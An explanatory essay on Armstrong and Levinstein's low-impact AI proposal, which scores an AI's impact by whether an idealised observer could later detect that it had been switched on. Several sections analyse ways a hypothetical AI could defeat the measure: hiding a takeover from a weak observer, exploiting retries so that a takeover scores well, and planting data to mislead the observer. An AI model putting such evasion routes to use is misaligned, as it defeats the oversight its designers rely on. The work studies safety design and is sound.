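# Judging an AI's impact by whether a future observer could tell it had been switched on

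## The idea of an AI that leaves no evidence of itself

In AI safety research, an impact measure is a rule for quantifying how much an AI changes the world, so that its designers can penalise large changes without foreseeing each one. Under one proposed measure, an AI's impact counts as low if an observer far more capable than any human, examining the world decades later, could not reliably tell whether the AI had ever run. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the idea in posts on the forum LessWrong between 2012 and 2014, and then in a paper with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about how to control advanced AI, contributed to the posts. All of this work is theoretical and concerns hypothetical systems much more capable than the people who build them. The method is to write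 down a goal, work out what such a system would do with it, and then fix the goal.

### Why a simple goal can have drastic results

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts from three instructions: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak AI would probably carry them out as intended, by improving a production line, sorting messages or looking for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful AI could instead stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or remove the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. The paperclip goal is worse because it has no natural stopping point. Seizing the Earth's resources, and then those of other planets, yields more paperclips than any modest plan, so a naive version of the goal requires it.

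Armstrong thought that something similar holds for most goals. In the comments under his November 2013 post *Reduced impact AI*, he cited Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and protect itself. One reader found this counterintuitive because people and other animals do not behave that way. Armstrong answered that the behaviour is strong in expected utility maximisers, systems that always choose the action with the highest average score by their goal, and that people are nowhere near being maximisers. The reader replied that researchers should then consider building other kinds of agent. He accepted only a weak form of Omohundro's argument and wanted a concrete model of the AI's design before accepting more. The low-impact proposals instead assume a maximiser and look for something safe for it to maximise.

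The usual remedy is to add the missing conditions to the goal (cure the patient, and don't kill anyone). Armstrong and Levinstein object that the list has to grow with the AI's power, to cover imprisonment, lost happiness, lost liberty and so on. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagine an AI that builds a house for a homeless family and strips the neighbouring houses for materials. Designers can penalise that damage once they have thought of it, but they cannot count on thinking of every kind in advance. Yudkowsky, in *Low impact*, adds that a list of forbidden effects goes out of date as soon as the AI becomes able to affect something new. Deciding which effects are "bad" or "important" also depends on the full complexity of human values. He hoped that "have fewer side effects" might have a simpler core, which an AI could learn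 from a manageable amount of training.

A reader of the 2013 post doubted that the proposal was any easier than coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's earlier idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Armstrong replied that the older idea needs ways to extract people's preferences, combine them, extrapolate them and check for errors, and that nobody had any of these even in principle. Reduced impact, he wrote, "requires that we solve physics and position". He saw it as a way to gain time, not as the final answer to controlling AI. In his first post on the subject, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), he suggested using that time to correct errors and improve security, and perhaps to work towards a friendly AI from a design that did not start out friendly.

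Some researchers doubt that impact measures can avoid the need to specify human values. Victoria Krakovna, who has designed impact measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure probably cannot be both independent of human values and useful, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, retell a case in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being is trivial by comparison. They conclude that somebody has to specify what matters to people before anyone can measure impact.

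Judging impact by detectability avoids part of this problem. It doesn't add up displaced masses, so nobody has to state how many lives outweigh a change in an orbit, and a later observer could hardly miss the death of humanity. But harmless traces count too, and an AI that must avoid every trace may be unable to do anything useful.

### The penalty and the bounded goal

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI a score with two parts:

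U = u − μR

Here u is the active goal, which scores outcomes by how well the AI has done its task. R is the penalty for impact, and μ (λ in some of the posts) sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task. The AI picks the action with the highest expected U.

The goal u has to be bounded, meaning its value can't exceed a fixed maximum. Otherwise the AI could always outweigh the penalty by raising u enough. If u counted paperclips, a plan that made a trillion of them and incurred a penalty of a million would still score nearly a trillion. The 2012 post therefore lets u rise with the number of paperclips up to a thousand and stay flat after that. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong's post of February 2013, lowers that threshold to one paperclip, so u is 0 if the AI makes none and 1 if it makes any.

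With invented numbers and μ set to 1, an AI that does nothing gets u = 0 and R = 0, so U = 0. An AI that makes a paperclip and little else might get u = 0.99 and R = 0.01, so U = 0.98. An AI that takes over the planet to make sure the paperclip exists and stays in existence might get u = 0.999999, but if R is then 50, U is about −49. The takeover adds less than 0.01 to u. To keep that gain small, the paper also requires that the AI can get close to the maximum of u without much difficulty. R has no upper limit.

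The bound also answers an objection that Yudkowsky made in the comments under the 2012 post. He wrote that giving an AI a huge penalty to minimise looked like an obvious recipe for something that would exert a great deal of power. Christiano shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the proposal but not this argument. The AI can always do nothing, and u lies between 0 and 1, so it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. This rules out any plan that involves massive nanotechnology, provided that R reliably assigns such plans a penalty that large.

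### Why counting changes does not work

Every act changes everything it can ever reach, so the obvious candidate for R, the amount of physical change, fails. Yudkowsky's example is a twitch of the thumb, whose gravitational ripples eventually exert infinitesimal forces on atoms at the other side of the galaxy. Armstrong's is that if the plant in his back garden had been a different species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* calls this the "fundamental challenge" of the approach. The world with the AI will inevitably differ from the world without it, and the difference grows with time.

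If every action, including inaction, incurs the same maximum penalty Rmax, then U = u − μRmax for all of them. Subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change how the actions rank, so the AI behaves as if it had no penalty. Yudkowsky thought this could come as a nasty surprise. During training, an AI might have a crude picture of cause and effect in which most actions affect only a few things, and its behaviour would look restrained. Once it learned enough physics to see that each action affects everything in its future, the restraint would disappear, possibly after the AI had become too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

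People want an AI with no *important* impact. It matters a lot if an AI escapes and eliminates humanity, but it matters little, as Armstrong and Levinstein put it, if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been. It is hard to express that difference without going back to a list of the things that matter.

### The forgotten Londoner and Mr. Y

Suppose that a person lived in London in the nineteenth century and that no record of them remains. Somebody gives us a partial description and asks whether, on all the evidence available today, this person existed. If we cannot tell, then we cannot distinguish the effects of whatever the person did from everything else that happened. This seems to Armstrong and Levinstein to be "a definitional example of low impact".

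The test depends on how the event is described, as noted in a footnote in the paper. Jack the Ripper's murders had an impact, yet nobody can now tell whether there was a serial killer of that name who had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, because we don't know his hair count. The formal version of the test avoids this problem by replacing the description with one definite physical event, the arrival or failure of the signal that switches the AI on.

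*Reduced impact AI* contains an earlier version of this idea, about a "Mr. Y". If we come back in 50 years and can find no evidence that Mr. Y ever existed, he "probably" had a minute impact. Armstrong then supposes that investigators analyse the whole world and the surrounding solar system very thoroughly, and feed the results to the most sophisticated computers. If they still find no evidence for or against Mr. Y's existence, he "certainly" had a reduced impact. A more powerful search supports a stronger conclusion, which is the reason for imagining an observer with almost unlimited powers.

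Armstrong wrote that reduced impact is hard to define, "but here is a sufficient condition": anything that passes the test has low impact, though some things that fail it may too. A Londoner whose name survives in a single parish register fails the test, but may have had no more impact than a neighbour whose record burned. If the condition is sufficient, the test's only errors are to fail harmless AIs, which is safer than passing harmful ones. It is harder to tell whether the condition is sufficient, because a person can be harmed without leaving any record.

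### Evidence in numbers

Armstrong uses two notions from probability theory to turn this idea into something an AI could calculate. A probability distribution over futures is a list of all the ways things might go, with a probability for each, adding up to 1. The proposals compare two such lists, one for the world where the AI runs and one for the world where it does not.

The other notion is the likelihood ratio, which measures evidence. Suppose a friend may have stayed in your flat while you were away, and you find a damp towel. The chance of a damp towel is 90 per cent if she stayed and 10 per cent if she did not, since the bathroom tap sometimes leaks. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, so the towel is nine times as probable if she stayed. A light left on in the kitchen, with a chance of 20 per cent if she stayed and 2 per cent if not, has a ratio of 10. When clues are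 independent, their ratios multiply, so these two together give 90. A pigeon on the balcony is equally probable either way, so it has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence.

The ratio measures only how well the clues separate the two cases, so how sure you end up also depends on what you believed beforehand. If you had thought the visit as likely as not, a ratio of 90 makes you about 99 per cent sure of it. If you had put the chance at one in a hundred, the same clues make you about 48 per cent sure.

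Suppose that your friend wants to leave no evidence, so she switches off the light and dries the towel every time. A dry towel is then certain if she stayed and 90 per cent probable if she did not. The ratio is about 1.1, which is slight evidence of a visit. To bring it to exactly 1, she would have to leave the towel damp on one visit in ten, just as the tap does. The flat has to look as it would have looked without her, with the same frequencies. Armstrong describes the AI's task in the same way, as "perfectly mimicking non-existence". For the AI, the ratio is the probability of the future data if the AI existed, divided by their probability if it never did. A large value means that the future contains a lot of evidence of the AI, and a value near 1 means that it contains hardly any.

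### From the 2012 post to the paper

The 2012 post, for which Armstrong thanked Christiano, begins by comparing the probabilities of possible futures with and without the AI directly, without an observer. This immediately raises a form of the particle problem. A world that contains the working AI has almost no probability in the distribution without it, so comparing the two distributions world by world makes them look completely different whatever the AI does. Armstrong suggested several ways round this. One was to group worlds that agree on a huge number of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. Another was to compare only the general shape of the two distributions. The approach he later thought most promising measures how informative the AI's existence is. If the AI's impact is low, people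 who did not know whether it had run should not go far wrong in their predictions.

The February 2013 post builds an example around that last idea. An AI sits in a box with tools and makes a paperclip, and after an hour an antimatter bomb destroys everything inside. A chaotically moving cloud of antimatter gas surrounds the box. The bomb and cloud are there to erase small differences, so that nobody could work out from the later state of the world whether there had been a paperclip. They are not meant to contain the AI, which Armstrong assumes could leave whenever it liked. The comparison of futures starts two hours after the experiment begins. The set-up assumes that the AI cannot "unravel chaos", that is, calculate a chaotic process forwards in exact detail. If the AI were somewhat better at this than expected, it would foresee small differences, its penalty would rise and doing nothing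 would become more attractive, which Armstrong regards as a safety feature.

*Reduced impact AI*, from November 2013, replaces the explosives with a private room, whose contents somebody shakes up vigorously once the AI has finished, and a delay of 50 years to let the remaining traces fade. The post also introduces the observer, a hypothetical and far more powerful version of the AI that searches a slice of the future for signs that the AI ever ran. Yudkowsky visited the Future of Humanity Institute that same month, and he and Armstrong worked out how to make the search concrete. *Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong 2014) reports the result. Even a harmless program in a shielded room emits a little radiation, so requiring no evidence at all is too strict. Armstrong and Yudkowsky instead have the observer draw data about the future at random, and they compare how much it needs to detect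 the AI with how much it needs to detect a trivial program that lists the digits of e.

The paper with Levinstein is dated 2015 and was posted to arXiv in May 2017. Armstrong (2017), in *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, introduced it to the forum as a write-up of the various ideas so far. Detection is one of the four families of measure in it, under a heading that ends in a question mark. Few people followed it up for some years. Matthew Barnett surveyed the first five years of the literature on impact measures and found four papers to discuss, including Armstrong's first post. The measures that later drew most attention score how far an action reduces the states that the agent can still reach, or changes how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Like Armstrong's work, they use a comparison with some baseline, often the world in which the agent takes no action, according to *A Definition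 of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).

Naiff and Goel divide any low-impact proposal into a default world for comparison, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what an action will do. For a measure based on detection, this means the designer has to choose the baseline (the world without the AI), the observer's powers and prior knowledge, the part of the future the observer may inspect, and the rule for counting the evidence found there.

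## The switch event and the world without the AI

Naiff and Goel discuss several baselines for measuring an AI's impact. If the penalty depends on how much the world has changed since the AI started, the AI has a reason to stop other people from changing it. If the comparison is with a world where the AI does nothing from now on, this causes problems when a sudden stop is dangerous, as it is for a self-driving car about to enter a bend. Armstrong and Levinstein compare against a world in which the AI never ran.

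Later work often replaces "never ran" with "takes no action". *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) says the two differ slightly, because an AI's presence alone can influence its surroundings. People who know that a very powerful AI is idle may well behave differently from people who know that it is off.

Both versions share a defect called offsetting. Suppose an AI earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the AI, so after earning the reward, the AI can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Some offsetting is welcome, such as closing the front door after going out to the shops. Lindner and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a baseline that encourages the AI to close the door but not to put the vase back.

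### A signal that may not arrive

Armstrong and Levinstein define the world without the AI as one where its on switch happens to fail. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire and passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts. ¬X is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. The off-world is the forecast of the future given ¬X. Calculating it means taking all the futures that seemed possible beforehand, discarding those in which the signal arrives, and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. The result is a spread of possible futures, because nobody knows exactly how things would go without the AI.

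This works only if the AI is not certain to start, because scaling up means dividing by the probability of ¬X, which would otherwise be zero. Armstrong had met this problem in *Utility indifference* (2010), where he wanted an AI that would not care whether a set of explosives destroyed it, and so would have no motive to disarm them. He tied the detonation to a random event and adjusted the AI's scores so that it valued both outcomes equally. If the AI worked out in advance that one outcome was impossible, the adjustment could require dividing zero by zero. He therefore preferred a quantum measurement, whose probability stays the same, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

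The chance of failure can still be very small. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a recession within five years if the gas blocks the signal. That figure is the same whether the gas blocks one signal in ten or one in a million, because the forecast covers only the cases where the signal is blocked. The designers want to use the AI, so they can set P(X) close to 1.

With the wire, the designers also avoid the harder question of what would have happened if the AI had never existed. An AI might not exist because its funders pulled out or because nobody invented computers, and each possibility gives a different world to compare with. Under ¬X, all the history before the switch stays the same, so the designers still built the AI and pressed the button, and the two worlds first differ inside the gas. Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015) generalizes this method. Designers choose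 a random event that the AI cannot manipulate, make the thing they care about depend on it, and define the alternative by the event's other outcome.

Christiano, commenting under that post, warned against making the alternative too unlikely, because conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. If the gas blocks one signal in a trillion, and there is one chance in a billion that a saboteur has cut the wire, sabotage is a thousand times more likely than a failure in the gas. A missing signal would then almost certainly mean that somebody had cut the wire, so the AI's forecast of the world without it would describe a world with a saboteur at large, not an ordinary one. If the gas blocked one signal in a thousand instead, sabotage would explain only about one failure in a million. The 30 per cent in the recession example stays fixed only while the gas is by far the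 most likely reason for a failure.

### When a blocked signal is a clue

Sabotage is one example of a more general problem, which is that a blocked signal can be evidence of things the blockage did not cause. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that their off-world uses ordinary conditional probability, and that someone interested in the causal consequences of X might prefer another kind of supposition. They keep conditional probability for simplicity.

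The choice can matter a lot. Suppose solar storms, which damage satellites and power grids, happen on one day in a hundred and also disturb the gas. The gas blocks one signal in 1,000 on stormy days and one in 100,000 on other days. Out of ten million launches, 100,000 fall on stormy days, and the signal fails in 100 of those. It fails in 99 of the other 9.9 million. So if the signal fails, the chance that there was a storm is about 50 per cent, and if it arrives, about 1 per cent.

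Under conditional probability, half the futures in the off-world contain storm damage. If the AI starts on a calm day, its world differs from this baseline before it acts. To match the baseline, it would have to knock out satellites and power grids in about half of all cases. A causal comparison instead uses the futures that would follow if something blocked the signal and everything before that stayed the same. The chance of a storm remains at 1 per cent, so the AI has no reason to touch the satellites.

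This is one of several ways to make "if things had been different" precise. In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, Armstrong later compared four, including ordinary conditioning and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which corresponds to the causal comparison here. Conditioning and the "do" operator agree if the noise in the wire is independent of everything that came before it, because a blocked signal then gives no information about the past. This is a good reason to use a quantum event and to keep the rest of the switch as simple as possible.

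### Reasoning about a world without oneself

Asking a running AI to consider ¬X is odd, because the signal must have arrived for it to be running. An AI that inferred this from its own existence, a form of anthropic reasoning, would give ¬X a probability of zero and have no baseline for measuring its impact.

In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong bans anthropic reasoning from the calculation. The AI has to judge both cases, the signal arriving and the signal being blocked, from b, the background information about the world before the switch event. He thinks this should be fine for an AI that can simulate physics, since a blocked signal is "a perfectly acceptable physical situation". An engineer standing on a bridge can likewise work out what would have happened if one of its bolts had failed.

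The ban also closes a loophole a reader proposed. The AI might come to believe that ¬X had happened and that it was running anyway, through some other cause. It would then be a different AI from the one the penalty describes, so the penalty would not restrict it. Armstrong replied that this sounded like the reasoning he had banned. He accepted a related worry, that the AI might misidentify itself or X in the world. The symbol X in its program has to refer to the actual signal in the actual wire, he wrote, "or else the whole method fails".

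Armstrong's February 2013 post about the paperclip and the antimatter bomb largely avoids the oddity by splitting the AI in two. A program called the master writes the source code for a second AI, the disciple, which does the work in the box. An event with a 50 per cent chance then decides whether the disciple receives a copy of the code. The master compares the futures in which the copying happens with those in which it doesn't. It exists in both, so it can consider the alternative without assuming its own absence. The random event also answers Christiano's objection, because chance is enough to explain why the code wasn't copied, without a saboteur. However, the designers get a working disciple only half the time.

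### What the room is for

A noisy wire doesn't help if everyone can see whether the signal got through. If the press films the launch and people tweet about it, an observer 50 years later can easily tell that the AI was switched on, whatever the AI does. If the measure of evidence has a maximum value, every plan then reaches it, and the penalty fails as it did when it counted physical changes.

That is why *Reduced impact AI* puts the AI in a private room. People outside see the same door whether or not the signal arrived, and after an hour a process overwrites the AI's mind. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the purpose of the room as minimising the difference between the worlds with X and ¬X, so that any visible impact comes from the AI's decisions and not from the fact that it is running. As with the bomb and the antimatter cloud, they do not rely on the walls to contain the AI.

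One reader asked how this improved on ordinary boxing, in which designers confine an AI and give it a single channel to the outside. Armstrong conceded that for the moment there was little difference between a reduced-impact AI and a really well boxed one, but he called his version "an epistemic boxing, not a physical one". Another reader pointed out that greater intelligence helps an AI escape an ordinary box, but helps an AI whose goal is to have little impact achieve that goal.

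The room can hide a successful start better than a failed one. If the designers asked for a drug and none comes out, they will soon work out that the signal failed and do something about it.

### After a failed start

The off-world includes whatever people do when the AI fails to start. Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that people may doubt their own estimates after seeing something they thought almost impossible, or may try again. Christiano also raised the first problem, writing that if a button that should work 99.999999 per cent of the time doesn't, the people who pressed it will probably panic. The AI would then be measuring its impact against a world in which people had panicked.

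A retry undermines the test. Suppose the designers press the button on Monday, the signal fails, and they repair the wire and press it again on Tuesday. The AI that starts on Tuesday is the same program with the same goal, so it makes the same plan. If that plan is to take over the planet to protect one paperclip, the takeover begins on Monday if the first signal arrives and on Tuesday if it fails. Fifty years later the two worlds are equally ruined, and an observer would find little to tell them apart. If the one-day difference did leave a trace, both versions could avoid it by waiting until the same date to begin.

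In the earlier example with invented numbers, a penalty of 50 brought the takeover's score down to about −49. Once the off-world contains a retry, R drops to almost nothing and the takeover's U rises to about 0.999999. An AI that quietly made its paperclip would have u = 0.99, so it could score at most 0.99. The takeover therefore scores higher, even though it registers as having almost no impact.

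This assumes that the AI treats its own choice and Tuesday's as a single decision. If it instead takes as given that the Tuesday version will behave well, a takeover on Monday stands out and incurs a penalty of 50, so it behaves well too. But if it takes as given that the Tuesday version will seize the planet, behaving well stands out, because the off-world is in ruins and this world is not. The penalty then pushes the AI towards ruining this world too. Both patterns are self-consistent, and the penalty doesn't favour the harmless one.

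Starting a different AI after the failure doesn't obviously help. If the replacement is safe, the designers didn't need the low-impact design, and if it is dangerous, the disaster it causes becomes part of the baseline. A reader asked Armstrong a simpler question, about a second AI that somebody builds within the 50 years for unrelated reasons. He said this is no problem because the second AI appears in both worlds, so the difference between X and ¬X remains as hard to detect as before.

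Armstrong proposed his first repair in *Humans get different counterfactuals*, a post from March 2015. The signal now has to pass two obstacles, Y, which blocks it 1 per cent of the time, and X, which blocks it with a tiny probability ε. People can't tell which of the two blocked the signal, though the AI may know. If ε is one in a million, then out of a million attempts Y blocks 10,000 and X blocks about one more, so anybody who sees a failure will be 99.99 per cent sure that Y caused it. In general the figure is about 1 − 100ε. The AI still uses ¬X, the world where X blocks the signal, as its baseline, but people in that world act as though Y had blocked it. A one-in-a-hundred failure gives them no reason to doubt their whole picture of reality, and it is likely enough that they can plan for it by taking out insurance or committing in advance not to try again.

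This deals well with the panic. It deals with the retry only as far as the commitment lasts for the whole period the observer's evidence covers, perhaps 50 years, and binds anyone else who has a copy of the program. It doesn't answer Christiano's point about strange beliefs, because the AI still conditions on an event with probability ε, and Y hides nothing from the AI. Since the designers have already accepted one failure in a hundred, they could use ¬Y as the baseline and do without the rarer event.

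For the retry, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting a method from *Acausal trade barriers*, another of Armstrong's posts from the same month. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that never interact, each of which expects the other to reason as it does. In his example, Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. Each can make one of the items it values, or ten of the items the other values. Because they are alike, both choose to make ten for the other, so each gets ten instead of one.

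Armstrong breaks the deal by changing Clippy's goal from p, the number of paperclips, to p′ = p − E(p|¬X), where E(p|¬X) is the number expected if Clippy had never started. Stapley cannot know whether Clippy exists, so it would make the ten paperclips anyway, and cooperation is now worth 10 − 10 = 0 to Clippy. If Clippy instead makes its own single paperclip, that is worth 1 − 0 = 1. With the same change to Stapley's goal, each agent values only what happens because it started, and both stop cooperating. Armstrong admitted in the post that he was "still quite confused by acausal trade" and had modelled it with a simpler problem he understood better.

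The subtraction only partly solves the retry problem. If the Tuesday version would do the job anyway, the Monday version gains almost nothing by doing it, whether it takes over the planet or quietly makes a paperclip. Both plans then score about zero, so the takeover ties with the paperclip plan instead of beating it. The takeover still isn't ruled out because the subtraction changes the goal u, while the fault lies in the penalty R.

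To penalize the takeover again, the designers would have to change the condition so that the off-world includes only futures in which the signal fails and nobody starts the AI afterwards. But if people would almost certainly have tried again, then something unusual, such as a war or a frightening discovery about AI, probably stopped them in those futures, and the baseline would consist mostly of futures with such events. The condition describes an ordinary world only if people have bound themselves not to retry, so this repair depends on the commitment in the first one.

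## The observer and how the AI predicts its verdict

Once the designers have a baseline, something has to compare it with the world in which the AI ran and judge whether the two look different. In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong rejects the obvious candidate, a human investigator, because a capable AI might hide its effects from every human, and because there might be no humans left to investigate, in which case an AI that killed everyone would pass the test.

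A real machine would also have to survive for 50 years in a world that the AI can change, so the AI could pass the test by breaking the machine or misleading the people who look after it. The machine would need to be more intelligent than the AI, and designers who could build such a machine safely would hardly need a low-impact AI. The machine's verdict would come 50 years after the AI acted.

Armstrong's observer is therefore hypothetical. The core of his AI is a probability module, which estimates how likely things are given some physics and some data. He imagines two versions of it. P′ is the one the AI has, with limited memory and time, and P is the same module with almost unlimited amounts of both. Nobody builds or runs P. It appears only in the definition of the penalty, much as one can define a number as the last digit of a calculation too large for any computer to finish. Before acting,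 the AI can use P′ to estimate what P would conclude.

### From a plan to a penalty

Suppose the AI is considering whether to make a paperclip and leave it in a desk drawer. P′ first forecasts what the slice S, the noisy data about the world in 50 years, would contain if it did. The result is a range of possible slices. In most of them the clip has disappeared among other clips, and in a few somebody noticed it and made a note. For each possible slice, P′ then estimates how probable P would think that data if the signal had arrived, and how probable if the gas had blocked it. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The penalty is the average ratio over the whole range:

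R = E′[ P(S | X, b) / P(S | ¬X, b) ]

E′ stands for an average that P′ calculates, and b is the background information.

With invented numbers, suppose that for the paperclip plan P′ puts 95 per cent on slices where P's ratio would be 1, and 5 per cent on slices where it would be 21. The average is 0.95 + 1.05, so R = 2. If the AI does nothing, the ratio is about 1 whatever happens, so R = 1. If it takes over the planet, R is at least a million. Suppose also that μ is 0.1, and that u is 0.99 for the paperclip, 0 for doing nothing and 0.999999 for the takeover. The paperclip then scores 0.79, doing nothing scores −0.1, and the takeover scores about −99,999. A perfectly hidden AI has a penalty of 1 here, rather than 0 as in the earlier examples, but every plan has a penalty of at least 1, so the difference doesn't affect the choice.

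P's ratio also depends on what P predicts a running AI would do. The background information b includes the AI's design, so P will predict the AI's likely plan, and the AI has to estimate that prediction while still choosing its plan. This is one reason Armstrong and Levinstein want P′ to be able to form estimates about itself as well as about P.

This circularity can make the penalty fail. Suppose P assigned zero probability to this AI ever seizing the planet. If the slice showed a planet under machine control, its probability under P would come entirely from other AIs, which could have appeared whether or not the signal arrived. The ratio would be close to 1, and the takeover would incur almost no penalty. A reader of the 2013 post asked a similar question, whether the AI could make it look to P as if a different project had built an AI like it and this one had never started. P has to assign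 some probability to the AI acting out of character, and the formula doesn't specify how much.

### Reasoning about a better reasoner

P′ can't find P's answer by running P, because that would require P's resources. Armstrong instead assumes a reflection principle, meaning that P′ can give sensible answers to questions about what P would output. For example, P′ might estimate whether P would be less uncertain than P′ is, or how much better P would do at a particular task. People make similar estimates all the time. A burglar who knows nothing about the chemistry of fingerprints still knows that a laboratory is more likely to identify him if he takes his gloves off.

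The assumption needs some mathematical support, because systems that reason about themselves run into paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that no sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences. Armstrong and Levinstein cite a 2013 draft by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate can still contain a function for its own "subjective probability".

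Call that function Q. Q cannot meet the strongest standard of accuracy about itself, which would be to give probability 1 to every true statement about its own values and 0 to every false one. Consider the sentence "Q gives this sentence a probability below 1". If Q gives it a probability below 1, the sentence is true, so the standard requires Q to give it probability 1, which is a contradiction. If Q gives it probability 1, the sentence is false, so Q has given probability 1 to a false statement about its own values. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a reader's guide to the draft, presents this argument.

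Christiano and his co-authors require slightly less. Whenever the probability that Q gives a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, Q must be certain that it lies between them. If the true value is 0.25, Q is certain that it is between 0.2499 and 0.2501, but may be unsure whether it is exactly 0.25. That small uncertainty is enough to avoid the contradiction. Take the sentence "Q gives this sentence a probability below 30 per cent". If Q gave it 40 per cent, Q would be certain that the value was above 30, so it would have to give the sentence 0 per cent instead. If Q gave it 20 per cent, Q would be certain that the sentence was true and would have to give it 100 per cent. The only value left is exactly 30 per cent, which is consistent because Q can't be sure which side of 30 its own figure falls on.

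This falls short of what P′ needs. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable Q exists, but gives no method for computing one. Q also can't assign probability 1 to the general claim that it is consistent in this way, because that leads to a contradiction. And the theorem covers the probabilities a system assigns to claims about itself, while P′ must assign probabilities to claims about a far stronger system. Later research has produced computable ways to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet checked, but their guarantees hold only in the long run, and the AI must get one estimate right. The 2013 result removes one reason for thinking that reflection is impossible, but Armstrong's proposal still assumes the rest of what P′ needs.

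The proposal makes a large assumption, that we know how a limited reasoner should think about its ideal version and how to make it refer to arbitrary physical data. One reader doubted that reduced impact was easier than coherent extrapolated volition because he thought that solving these two problems would be most of the work for the more ambitious project too.

### How strong the observer should be

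Designers can weaken the observer by blurring its data, limiting its computing power or restricting what it knows beforehand.

The weakest observer is a clerk with an office inventory that records paperclips to the nearest box. If the AI adds one clip to a drawer, the inventory is equally probable whether or not the AI ran, so the ratio is 1. But because the clerk looks only at the inventory, an AI that seized a steelworks and altered the inventory to hide the seizure would also get a ratio of 1.

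A forensic laboratory is a better observer. Suppose its microscope can reveal that somebody bent the clip with an improvised tool. It finds such marks in 90 per cent of cases where the AI ran and in 3 per cent of cases where it didn't, since office workers sometimes fiddle with clips, so the ratio is 30. The AI can reduce this by bending the wire more neatly, but altering the inventory will not hide a missing steelworks from the laboratory. The penalty now differs between the two plans and is lower for the tidier one.

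The strongest observer knows the exact position and velocity of every particle in the slice and has unlimited computing power. Because the AI's processor warmed the air in the room, this observer can run physics backwards until it sees the signal pass through the gas. It doesn't need the clip to tell that the AI was switched on, and it could tell just as easily if the AI did nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the third case may be unavoidable. They write that an unbounded observer with the whole slice might always detect the AI, "no matter how low impact it attempts to have". They propose giving P random samples of the data instead, as in the scheme Armstrong worked out with Yudkowsky.

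In 2013 a reader objected that P seemed to be omniscient, and that any limits on it would be extra settings with no natural values, each of which could ruin the scheme. With too much noise the AI could take over unnoticed, and with too little the ratio would be far from 1 whatever the AI did. Armstrong replied that the setting was "not so sensitive". After 50 years, he argued, what happened in the private room would be very hard to detect even with little noise. An AI spreading across the universe would be easy to detect even with a lot of noise, if only because people would have recorded it and broadcast messages about it. Short of "stupid amounts of noise", he expected mistakes to be on the safe side: P′ would predict that P could always tell whether the AI had been switched on, and the AI would do nothing.

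The reply is right about the extremes, since a moderately blurred observer would miss the paperclip and catch the conquest. It is less informative about plans in between, such as quietly buying influence over a government, where the amount of noise could decide the verdict. Making P very strong is not safe by default either, because Armstrong's AI does nothing only if doing nothing still has a lower penalty than the alternatives. If P is so strong that every plan gets the same maximum penalty, the AI is again free to pursue u.

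The AI might also attack the observer through the data. One reader proposed that it could plant a message in the slice that would persuade P to lie, hide a program there more powerful than P, or arrange matter so that any physical copy of the data would turn into a machine that destroyed P. Armstrong thought these attacks would fail as stated. P is "a theoretical, platonic construction", so there is nothing to destroy, and a program more powerful than something with arbitrary power doesn't seem possible. To guard against persuasion, he suggested defining P to care only about the output of its calculation, not about the real world. The reader then asked about weaknesses in ideal reasoning, such as the choice of prior probabilities, and Armstrong said he would think about it.

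These replies protect P better than they protect P′, the AI's estimate of P. The AI acts on P′, so it could still go ahead with a plan that wouldn't fool P if P′ wrongly predicted that it would.

### A predictor with only one future

Barnett raised a difficulty for any comparison of probability distributions. One idea in the 2015 paper is that probability spreads widely over possible futures if there is no powerful AI and concentrates on a few if there is one. But he noted that a sufficiently advanced predictor puts nearly all its probability on the actual future, whatever the AI does, so the method works only with fairly poor predictors.

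A perfect P would assign all its probability to one exact history given X and to a different one given ¬X. Every slice would then rule out one of the two histories, so the paperclip would give as much evidence as the conquest.

P has unlimited computing power but limited information, because b is all it has about the past and its data about the future are noisy. If b described every particle in the gas, P could calculate in advance whether the signal would get through, and one of the two cases would have probability zero before the comparison began. With an ordinary description of the world, P has to spread its probability over all the histories that fit, and in chaotic systems such as the weather these soon become very different. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the measure, but it limits what the designers may put into b and S, and it shows that "an observer with all the evidence"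 can't be taken literally.

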